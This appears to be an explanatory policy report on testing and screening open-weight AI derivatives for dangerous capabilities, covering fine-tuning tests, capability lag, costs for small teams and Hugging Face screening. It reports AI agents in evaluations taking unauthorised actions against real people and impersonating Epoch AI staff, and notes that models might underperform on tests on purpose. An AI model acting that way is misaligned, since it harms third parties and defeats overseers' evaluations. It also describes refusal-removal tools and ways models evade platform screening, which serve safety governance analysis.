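### How often developers run these tests

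In a survey published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a wider review for the research organisation RAND. They checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against evaluation practices they proposed for open weights. Only one family met the first four practices, and most met none.

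A second developer, the American company Thinking Machines, reported such a test in July 2026 in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Four outside organisations tested its model Inkling before release, including FAR.AI for weapons-related and cyber capabilities. The company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran its own tests of dangerous skills on them. These versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models.

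This test was narrower than OpenAI's, which included specialist biology and cyber training. The fine-tuning Thinking Machines describes targeted compliance, so it gives a better estimate of the base model's capability but little evidence of how much specialist training could add. In the hypothetical example, this test would establish the 40% but not the 12 points.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights until 28 August. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), a report on the German AI news site KIberblick, Z.ai explained that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The company reported a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. If a developer can misjudge the skills its own training will produce, we should have even less confidence in its forecast of the skills others will add.

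Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered wider access through its own service, and released the weights last. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that, to the knowledge of a researcher at Concordia AI, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai later published calls for worst-case fine-tuning, but its account of the GLM-5.3 release mentions only partner testing and unspecified safety evaluations.

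The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's refusals 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but CAISI and others have reported similarly weak cyber safeguards in recent Chinese open-weight models.

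Governments test some of these models, but usually after the weights are released. In 2026, the United States began a voluntary safety review of models before release. The review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

### How long a result stays valid

A base model's weights don't change after release, but the largest possible gain can keep growing as researchers publish better training methods and new datasets, and developers write better software for running models as agents. Each new closed model can also serve as a stronger teacher for distillation.

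The cyber results described earlier show the danger of relying on an old estimate. In 2025, OpenAI achieved a small gain by fine-tuning gpt-oss for cyber tasks. Anyone who treated that gain as a general limit would have badly underestimated the Qwen model that gained 41.5 points in 2026. The models and tests differ too much, however, to show how far training methods had improved.

A developer could give its estimate an expiry date. In the hypothetical example, the evaluators' best version scored 47%, 13 points below the threshold. Suppose they allow 5 points for attackers with better data, leaving a margin of 8. If new methods and tools add about one point a month, the estimate would expire after about eight months. The monthly rate would be a guess at first, but the developer could improve it by repeating the test with current tools.

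Tse and colleagues instead recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, post-training methods, architecture, ability to use tools and act as an agent, or mode of release. These triggers for retesting are useful between versions of a model but less useful once the weights are public, because most of the relevant changes then happen outside the company and nobody has to tell the developer about them. Developers of open-weight models would need additional triggers, such as a stronger teacher model, a published fine-tuning method that works on a similar base, or a new dataset covering material that the developer filtered out.

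Defenders can learn from even a late retest that they have less time than they thought, and hosting platforms can learn which families of derivatives to worry about.

### How much headroom is left

Open-weight models have come close enough to closed ones that the strongest may have no headroom left in some fields. Several groups measure the lag between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model matching it.

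AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a cyber estimate from October, and Epoch also tracks general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general benchmarks.

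| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

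The figures depend partly on the method. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. All of these comparisons use publicly available closed models, so the lag behind companies' private models may be longer.

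The lag also depends on the skill. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at developing exploits, but ahead of GLM-5.2. AISI considers its network result weaker evidence than its short-task results because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap in cyber capability appears to have narrowed.

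For cyber operations, direct evidence now matters more than the lag. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that were published but not yet delivered to users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. If a hazard threshold covers that kind of work, GLM-5.3 has already crossed it, and its derivatives can be dangerous without any gain in capability.

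There is less evidence for biology. The Next Web reports that SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High for biology and chemistry. Open-weight models have improved since GLM-5.2 came out in June, so the best have probably reached a similar level, but none of the lag figures in the table measures biology.

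The headroom argument is therefore most useful for smaller and older models, where a large margin below the threshold can justify leaving derivatives untested for a while. For the strongest open-weight models, it is sensible to assume that any derivative that still works well is dangerous in cyber operations, and perhaps in biology.

### When a similar model is already available

A developer whose model has little headroom can instead argue that releasing it may do little harm if people can already download an equally dangerous model. The harm that a release adds to what is already available is its marginal risk.

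Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling mainly on a comparison with models people could already download. Because some of those models were at least as strong in the dangerous fields, the company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It called that finding important but not sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

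The reasoning is sound for a single decision. Withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equivalent, and it denies the model to researchers and defenders. But small increases can add up when every developer reasons this way. Suppose the threshold is 60%, the best available model reaches 50% after tampering, and each developer agrees to release only models that score at most two points above the best one available. The fifth release can reach 60% without any developer breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues raised the same concern about their own comparison for gpt-oss.

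Small steps do give defenders more time to adapt than one large step. AISI describes the lag behind closed models as time for defenders to prepare, and Thinking Machines argues that a model too risky to release today may become safer to release as defences improve. But this benefit depends on defences improving between releases, and a rule that compares each model with the previous one doesn't check whether they have.

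Basing the level of testing on a comparison with closed models can also weaken it. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for releases that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. The frontier keeps moving, so a model could qualify for lighter testing even if it is more capable than a closed model that its developer treated as High a year earlier. The framework partly corrects for this by asking developers to review cumulative trends periodically. A fixed threshold would correct for it more directly, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for common standards that set clear thresholds for open release.

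Marginal risk is a better guide to whether a release matters than to whether a model is dangerous, so developers need to report both comparisons. The comparison with other models should also account for who can run them. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB, which KIberblick calls a brutal hardware requirement. If the biotechnology team's derivative gave the same help with virology on an ordinary laptop, it would not raise the highest available score, but many more people could get that help.

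## What do small fine-tuners lack to run such tests?

When tests of a base model can't show how dangerous its derivatives might be, the people who made a derivative are well placed to test it. The three-person biotechnology team knows which papers it used, has both versions of the model, and could rent enough computing power for a basic test. It mainly lacks expert labour and access to good questions.

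### What a credible test would cost

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* gives rough costs for building biology tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists costs for running general tests of AI agents (models that use tools and work in steps). The table combines these costs with staffing figures from two biology evaluations.

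| Requirement | Example | Cost or staffing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Open-ended questioning of GPT-5.5 | Three PhDs, about 22 hours in total | SecureBio |
| New question set | A typical biology benchmark | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | SecureBio |
| Expert baseline | ABC-Bench | 175 hours of work, at $200 per finished task | Liu and colleagues |
| Grading | PaperBench, on reproducing AI research | $1,320 with a cheap AI grader, about $16,600 with a stronger one | Hugging Face |
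| Computing | GAIA, a test of general assistants | $7.80 to $2,829 per run | Hugging Face |
| Human uplift study | A study large enough to be informative | Millions of dollars | SecureBio |

The team wouldn't have to pay for everything in the table. It could reuse published expert scores if it could get the question set behind them, and it can compare its derivative with the base model without recruiting human participants. Reused scores need some care, though, because Liu and colleagues suspect that their experts scored lower for having to write code for tasks they would normally do with dedicated DNA-design software.

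Computing is a smaller obstacle for this team than the table suggests. The highest prices are for commercial models, whose owners charge for every token. The team can run its own model on eight rented H100 chips for $20 an hour, at Hugging Face's hourly rate of $2.50 per chip. Multiple-choice tests are also easy to shorten. One group cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated models' scores with an error of about 2%, although an error of that size could hide a small gain. Researchers have shortened agent tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, and every repeated run adds to the cost. According to the article, a laboratory able to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model can't assume it can afford the benchmarks the field takes seriously.

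Spending more doesn't make up for a lack of skill in elicitation. On GAIA, one combination of model and software scored 28.5% for $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. A team that chose its software badly could pay more and still underestimate its model's capabilities.

Biological experts are harder to hire than chips are to rent. The biotechnology team's members know their own assays, but that doesn't qualify them to judge advice about recovering a virus. SecureBio's three testers had 36 years of combined laboratory experience, in fields from virus evolution to gut microbiology. Even so, GPT-5.5 refused so often in two of the testers' specialties that they struggled to find the limits of its knowledge. The biotechnology team could avoid this by removing its model's refusals, but it would then have an uncensored copy, and perhaps a file of hazardous answers, on an ordinary company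 computer.

Cyber tests need an isolated environment, and even professional evaluators have failed to contain their agents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, agents in another evaluator's tests probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff in October 2026. The biotechnology team could keep its test machine offline, but then it couldn't measure what the model achieves with web search.

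### Why the best questions are private

A direct test of help with a biological weapon would contain realistic requests and correct answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark and think publishing one could create significant security risks. They released their own harmful requests without answers. Liu and colleagues withheld the prompt for their task on evading DNA screening. A contractor funded through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but their release had to wait for a review for hazardous information, according to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

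Publishing a test also makes contamination more likely. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, says in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that it keeps its questions private for this reason. SecureBio withholds some tasks from everyone and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the tasks it has shared. It also adds canary strings, unique pieces of text that help reveal a leak. A malicious fine-tuner could also use a leaked answer key as training data and to measure progress.

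SecureBio acknowledges that keeping a test's dataset fully private can mean giving up outside scrutiny, and that sharing it with auditors only partly solves the problem.

The terms of access favour established institutions. The Frontier Model Forum says the Virology Capabilities Test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biological safety. A three-person team at a small company doesn't clearly belong to any of those groups. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio has never published several of its other biology tests and that it licenses evaluations to several frontier laboratories.

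SecureBio's current rules forbid companies to train on any part of its tests. For private tests, it withholds solutions and reports only overall scores so that developers can't target particular tasks. It may decline an evaluation if protections against harmful use are inadequate. It asks some for-profit companies to cover the costs, but never makes payment depend on the results. It also requests a version of each model without safety training, which the biotechnology team could supply. The rules set no minimum size for a developer, but they don't guarantee a test to every developer that asks.

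### What modifiers publish

*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation of 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024. Excluding placeholder text such as "More information needed", about 15.9% included some evaluation, and 2.2% described risks or limitations. A section on risks may discuss only biased predictions or common errors, so the share that mentions dangerous capability is probably far below 2.2%. The sample includes base models and image models as well as derivatives of language models, and practice may have changed since 2024.

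Individuals contributed about 88% of the models, and most received no outside input through the platform. Writing about risk can be hard to do alone. Hugging Face's research found that people considered the risks section the longest and most difficult part of a model's documentation.

In a smaller sample of 7,092 models with public training data, the odds that a model's documentation covered risks were about 2.5 times as high if it also reported an evaluation. But among 789 models that competed on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, an accuracy one standard deviation higher was associated with 53% lower odds of documenting risks. The study can't show that competition caused this, but the leaderboard encouraged modifiers to improve accuracy without giving them a reason to look for hazards.

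That leaderboard ranked models on six tests covering school science, common sense (two tests), broad academic knowledge, popular misconceptions and school arithmetic. None was designed to measure whether a model could help with weapons or hacking.

Hobbyists who compare uncensored models often test more than this. The Abliterlitics comparison of Gemma variants, described earlier, also covered refusals and graduate-level science. But it doesn't show whether any of the variants can find the mistake in a virology protocol or complete a long attack.

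### What help the team could get

The free Safety Gap Toolkit from Dombrowski and colleagues would let the team measure whether its training had weakened the model's refusals or changed its WMDP score. On a machine with eight H100s, the toolkit can remove refusals from models of up to about 300 billion parameters, but not from already compressed models. With *TamperBench*, the team could attack its own derivative under many training settings to see how easily someone else could remove its safeguards. Neither toolkit would show whether the model can guide a beginner through laboratory work.

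Public tests are most useful when a model does badly on them. If the team gets the best performance it can out of its derivative and the model still can't answer WMDP's virology questions, it probably can't guide a novice through the harder practical work. SecureBio accepts poor results as evidence for ruling out a danger, but warns that wrongly clearing a model is far worse than a false alarm. A high WMDP score would be inconclusive, since the test mostly measures recall. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that frontier models are outgrowing the public cyber tests. Those tests may still be hard enough for a small derivative.

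BioTIER may be the restricted biology test the team has the best chance of getting, but it measures refusals rather than capability. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request its 542 prompts, which 15 PhD-level experts wrote by hand.

Independent evaluators mostly test prominent models. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models, but it focuses on frontier releases. Its chemical and biological benchmarks measure how well safeguards resist jailbreaks, which matters little for a derivative model whose users can remove the safeguards.

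Government institutes also focus on the leading laboratories. AISI gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with them, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Before the American institute became CAISI, it made a broader offer, which Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* described as voluntary testing for "model builders of all sizes". The examples given were maths, reasoning and coding, so the biotechnology team might have learned nothing about virology. The European Commission has hired a consortium led by FAR.AI, in which SecureBio (2026) is developing tests for biological threats to support the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them.

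A shared testing service could help small teams without revealing the questions to them. A team would send its weights to an evaluator, which would run private tests and return a short result. The evaluator could test each popular base model once and reuse that score for every derivative, as long as the test conditions stayed the same. Hugging Face describes a common format for publishing detailed results so that different groups don't pay for the same runs. Detailed results from a hazardous test could reveal answers, so this service would have to share only overall scores.

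A malicious fine-tuner could also misuse such a service by submitting fifty versions of a model and keeping the one with the highest score. To prevent this, the evaluator could check who is asking, limit the number of submissions and report only whether a model needs further review.

### Should small teams have to test?

EU law requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to the tests the AI Act requires in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. A required test must be informative about the risk and cost no more than any equally informative test, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. The paper is about large providers, but the same conditions are useful for judging demands on small fine-tuners.

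Expert tests of every derivative would fail the last condition. If each of the 456,545 models in the Hugging Face study received the 22 hours of expert questioning that SecureBio gave GPT-5.5, the work would take about 10 million hours, or roughly 5,000 years for one full-time expert. Nearly all of that time would go to harmless projects. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that comprehensive evaluation may be untenable for small volunteer teams, and they recommend clearer priorities and more accessible testing tools. Anyone who set out to build a dangerous model would ignore a universal duty to test, and the duty would give far more people access to hazardous questions unless evaluators ran all the tests themselves.

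There is still a case for requiring some testing from small teams, because some dangerous gains could be accidental and the team knows better than anyone what went into its model. Mougan and colleagues say that regulators should weigh a test's burden against the provider's capacity, its release strategy and how far its constraints are self-inflicted. The biotechnology team has little money, but it chose to publish weights that it can't recall. Its small size is a good reason to make the required test cheaper, though less of a reason to waive testing altogether.

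Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and adding expensive ones only when the early results are worrying or unclear. Their example is finding flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval shows a model the section of code that contains a planted flaw, so it is reassuring if the model fails, but only a weak warning if it succeeds. BountyBench is closer to real security work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if a model showed signs of higher risk.

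For derivatives, the first step could be a few questions about how someone made the model. Reasons to test further would include training on virology data that the base model's developer left out, extensive training on hacking tasks, and a base model already close to a hazard threshold.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 derivatives, 10 are dangerous. The questions flag 8 of them, along with 2% of the harmless ones, or about 200. If experts spend 22 hours on each flagged model, they need about 4,600 hours, compared with 220,000 for testing them all. But they never test the two dangerous models that the questions missed. The questions could also have missed the filtered protein model described earlier, which recovered part of its missing ability from non-viral data.

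The biotechnology team could search its forty thousand papers for work on viruses in an afternoon. It would have more trouble establishing whether the base model's developer had filtered out such work, because it has to rely on what the developer published. If the papers include a lot of virology and the developer's documentation doesn't settle the question, the team should keep its weights private until someone with access to restricted tests has examined the model.

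## Can hosting platforms screen the models uploaded to them?

Small teams usually lack the experts and restricted questions for a credible test, but they tend to publish through the same few hosting platforms. Hugging Face holds every file uploaded to it, so it could test a model before anyone downloads it, but the obstacle is the number of models. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories (pages that hold a model's files and description) on the site on 28 February 2026. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had counted 2,142,823 in October 2025, so the site was gaining more than 100,000 a month.

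### How many models are openly uncensored

Nobody has counted the dangerous derivatives. Researchers have instead counted models whose uploaders advertise that they removed the refusals.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched model names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "jailbreak". *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) searched more widely, using 55 terms in several languages and crawling known uploaders' pages, then used GPT-5 to sort the results. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a later count based on the labels "abliterated", "uncensored" and "heretic". The last refers to Heretic, a popular tool for removing refusals.

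| Source | Date | Repositories | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Language models matching broad keywords, including "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,360 | 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with one of three labels |

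The most recent count is the smallest because the search was narrower, so it isn't evidence that uploaders have lost interest. The keyword "roleplay" matches storytelling models whose makers may never have changed how they refuse requests. Two thirds of the models in the largest count are compressed copies of others on the list. GPT-5 rejected about 30% of the candidates that 10a Labs found, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Even the largest count is less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face.

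Sokhansanj found 1,303 accounts whose uncensored models had 43.1 million downloads, but five accounts had 60.6% of those downloads and twenty had 85.8%. Most appeared to belong to individuals or small teams. The total is close to the 38.4 million downloads of a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This total doesn't measure how many people use uncensored models, because someone who runs a model on a new machine may download it again.

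The people who repackage uncensored models are mostly different from the people who make them. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had made an uncensored model, and 61% of them had made only one. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. The largest of these, mradermacher, takes requests from the public. Heretic, a tool released in late 2025, reduced the work of making an uncensored model to a single command. Uploaders published about 89 new uncensored models a month before its release and about 338 a month afterwards.

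These counts concern models' willingness to comply with unsafe requests, and none of the censuses measured whether a model could give correct advice about a virus. The label is unreliable even as a sign of willingness. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for five unmodified ones. But one "abliterated" model complied with only 35%, less than the 41% for an unmodified model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

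### What platforms do today

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and uploaders can appeal. Uploaders must reduce the risk of misuse before they publish material that could help generate child abuse images or pro-terror content.

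The cyber rule depends on what a model is designed for. Someone who removes a model's refusals hasn't necessarily designed it for hacking, and the biotechnology team designed its model to answer questions about assays. Another clause, which ConductAtlas quotes, lets Hugging Face moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances. That clause might allow Hugging Face to act against the team's model, but it sets no capability threshold for doing so. It stresses consent instead, as did Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* in 2023. Consent is a sensible test for a fake image of a real person, but it offers little guidance on a model that can troubleshoot virology experiments.

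GitHub, where developers share code, judges AI tools in context. The factors listed in its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* include how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains and which sites it links to. A reviewer who follows that approach can catch a tool advertised for harm, but would probably pass a model whose makers didn't know it was dangerous.

A malware scan wouldn't catch that model either, because it checks the file for code that could attack the computer of whoever opens it. It doesn't measure the model's knowledge or capabilities.

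Uploaders can choose to require people to accept conditions before downloading the files. A "not-for-all-audiences" tag produces a warning, but Hugging Face says visitors can click through it to the page.

Anyone can report a repository for an ethical or legal problem. Hugging Face's *Moderation* says that the report opens a public discussion. This is a poor way to report a biological hazard, because a researcher who found that a derivative gave correct advice about a pathogen would alert everyone who might want such a model.

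In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that an uploader called Audnai had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same uploader was still available in November, as was an unrestricted Kimi K3.1. A GLM-5.3 derivative from a different uploader was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

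Enforcement has also lagged behind the rules for image and video models, where violations are much easier to spot. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models, some with explicit file names, made to generate pornographic images of celebrities, which the platform's content policy forbids. If models like those stay up, moderators are unlikely to notice a text model whose danger appears only in its answers to expert questions.

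There is less evidence about ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site in China, which 10a Labs left out of its census. Tse and colleagues list ModelScope, Hugging Face and GitHub as places where outsiders can inspect models after release. They also cite TC260, a Chinese standards committee that wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and tell users about the risks. These aims don't show how ModelScope handles any particular upload.

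No platform is publicly known to run dangerous-capability evaluations on uploaded models. Hugging Face's moderation page covers reporting and blocking but doesn't mention such tests.

### A workable screening sequence

A platform couldn't fully evaluate every upload, but it could rule out most of them with quick checks and save expert time for the rest.

A hosting platform could start by using software to search each model's name, tags, description and stated base model for references to virology, exploits or removed refusals. This takes almost no extra resources because the platform already stores these records, whereas outsiders face limits on how fast they can request them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) included only models with more than 100 downloads, to limit the work of generating a structured record of what went into each one. A platform looking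 for hazards shouldn't use such a cutoff, because every new upload starts with no downloads and an attacker may need to download a model only once.

Stated lineage is more useful than an "uncensored" label because it lets the platform apply what it knows about the base model. Xu and colleagues wrote software that finds parent models in tags and descriptions. In a sample, it recovered about 94% of the parents that an AI judge had identified. But such software can't recover information that uploaders leave out, and in the census by 10a Labs, 6.3% of repositories had no identifiable base model.

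The platform would next look up the size and tested capability of the base model. If worst-case fine-tuning left the base model far below every hazard threshold, the platform can postpone testing its derivatives, so this step requires one careful evaluation per base model. The platform can apply a model's result to compressed copies of it and treat a merge as at least as capable as its strongest parent.

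Filtering by base model would miss a small model distilled from a much stronger teacher, or a derivative whose uploader lied about its origin. It would also miss fine-tuning that restores dangerous knowledge if the base model scored low only because its developer had filtered that knowledge out of the training data. The platform should therefore send models with no stated parent, models trained on virology or exploit data, and merges of specialist models to the next stage regardless of their base. Methods that infer lineage from the weights could help catch false claims about a model's origin.

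For the models that remain, the platform could run a few hundred multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects and compare each score with the base model's. It could keep the questions private, since uploaders wouldn't need to see them. If each test takes ten minutes on one H100 chip at $2.50 an hour, screening would cost about 42 cents per model, or $42,000 for 100,000 models and $830,000 for two million. The largest models would cost more because they need several chips. A short test like this mostly measures recall, so it could miss gains in practical troubleshooting. It could also miss models trained to underperform on such tests. Models of proteins and genomes don't answer written questions and would need separate tests.

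Experts would then evaluate the few models left, with the models' refusals removed and proper tools available to them. Even a good evaluation can't find a danger that comes from the software around a model. 10a Labs found nine malware generators and 257 cybersecurity tools on GitHub that used uncensored models. The malicious part of these projects came from prompts, connected tools and the interface, with no further change to the weights.

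The platform would have to do this screening before publication, since it can't recall copies afterwards. The automated stages might delay an upload by minutes or hours, which most uploaders would hardly notice. A full evaluation of the few flagged models could take weeks, so the platform would need to withhold them or limit them to approved users in the meantime.

### Why a good screen still produces mostly false alarms

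Suppose a platform hosts 2 million models and 200 of them are dangerous. An automated screen catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

dangerous models flagged = 0.95 × 200 = 190

harmless models flagged = 0.01 × 1,999,800 ≈ 20,000

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged models is dangerous, even though the screen is very accurate, because dangerous models are so rare here that false alarms far outnumber correct flags. Giving each flagged model the 22 hours of expert questioning that SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 would take about 444,000 hours, or more than 200 years for one full-time expert.

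Now suppose the platform first sets aside every model whose base is far below the threshold. That leaves 100,000 models, including 180 of the 200 dangerous ones.

| | Screen all models | Filter by base model first |
|---|---|---|
| Models screened | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous models flagged | 190 | 171 |
| Harmless models flagged | 19,998 | 998 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 0.9% | 15% |
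| Dangerous models missed | 10 | 29 |
| Expert time at 22 hours each | 444,000 hours | 26,000 hours |

The filter cuts the experts' work by 94%, but the platform misses nearly three times as many dangerous models as it would without the filter. Twenty of the 29 never reach the automated questions. Testing a random sample of the excluded models wouldn't find many of these, because only one in 95,000 is dangerous. It would be more productive to look for specific warning signs, such as a small model with no stated parent that does unusually well on general science.

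The platform could also reduce the work by skipping compressed copies, which make up 66% of the repositories in the census by 10a Labs. If they made up the same share of the flagged models, testing only the originals would cut the work to about 8,700 hours, which four or five experts could do in a year. New uploads would add to that work. If there were 100,000 a month and 5% got past the filter, the screen would produce about 50 false alarms a month.

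These results depend heavily on the assumed numbers, and nobody knows how many derivatives on Hugging Face are dangerous. Lowering the false-alarm rate would save experts far more work than catching a few more dangerous models would add. Without the filter, cutting the rate from 1% to 0.5% would spare them about 10,000 evaluations.

The example also assumes that dangerous models are rare, which may no longer be true for cyber operations. If GLM-5.3 is above the threshold, so is nearly every working derivative of it, and testing them one by one would waste money. The platform would have to set a policy for the whole family. Removing one derivative while leaving the original available does little to prevent misuse, since GLM-5.3's refusals are weak and people can remove them with free tools.

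### How models get past a platform

The simplest way to evade screening is to give a model a vague name. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that some of them reappeared on Hugging Face, where the uploaders seemed to be hiding the models' purpose. Two University of Zurich researchers had a list of the deleted models that included each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. A platform can use hashes to block exact copies, but compressing a file or changing even one weight changes its hash.

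Compressed copies also keep models available after the originals are removed. The original uncensored models that 10a Labs found had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each. One account, huihui-ai, had published 192 originals, which other people had turned into roughly 1,800 copies. Another account, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face after the census along with its 936 compressed models, but downstream copies remained. Many developers also don't download models directly from Hugging Face. Of 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, 43% mentioned Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models, and only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

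Three accounts make more than half of the compressed copies, so 10a Labs argues that action on those accounts would affect more of the supply than action against the many makers of the original models. A platform could ask the three accounts to compress only models that have passed its screen. The effect might not last, because compression is routine work that others could take over.

Removing a model achieves more when the model is hard to remake. Anyone with Heretic and suitable hardware can produce another copy without refusals, so deleting one hardly limits access. A derivative trained for months on specialist data is much harder to replace. If Hugging Face removed one before many people had downloaded it, that could keep its added capability from spreading widely. Platforms therefore have good reason to focus on finding capability gains, even though missing refusals are easier to find.

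Some sharing bypasses public platforms, since people can pass weights around through private repositories, their own servers or direct links. Others use a model without handling the weights. 10a Labs found 110 applications with links to the messaging service Telegram, where an uncensored model can run as a chatbot.

### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

Many developers publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, such as surveillance or malware. A fine-tuned model automatically inherits the original's abilities, but the licence conditions stay visible only if each new uploader repeats them. Xu and colleagues measured how often uploaders do this by tracing 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models with such conditions.

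The share of descendants that still showed the conditions halved every 1.31 steps:

share remaining after h steps ≈ 0.5^(h ÷ 1.31)

A model fine-tuned from the original is one step away, and a compressed copy of that model is two. The formula gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Xu and colleagues also found that, for 38% of models one step away, public records were good enough to work out which conditions still applied. That share fell to 9% after seven steps, although the decline wasn't smooth. The conditions may still be legally binding, but a downloader or regulator often can't tell from the model's page that they exist.

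Open sharing doesn't make this loss inevitable. For comparison, the researchers looked at PyPI, a public collection of Python software, where packages list their dependencies in a machine-readable form. Licences there became less restrictive over the first two steps and then levelled off.

Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that a platform could adopt. Two copied missing licence information from a model's ancestors. These made no difference to how far the records could be followed until the platform enforced them for more than half of the models with missing information, because many families had no ancestor with a usable licence. The third rule required every model to have a declared licence, and treated the model as restricted if none could be copied from an ancestor. At 75% enforcement, the share of models with usable records fell below a fifth after about 20 steps on average, instead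 of seven, though the simulations varied widely.

Part of that improvement comes from the rule's design, because marking an unknown model as restricted gives it a definite status without revealing anything about it. Uploaders can also enter false information in a required field. A similar rule for lineage would still help with screening, because honest uploaders who now leave the base model blank would have to name it. The researchers suggest that platforms keep their own register of which models came from which, so that the record doesn't depend on uploaders' descriptions.

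A licence can't stop someone from misusing a model they have already downloaded. Knowing which base model and data went into a model helps with detection, but platforms mostly rely on uploaders' voluntary descriptions for this information.

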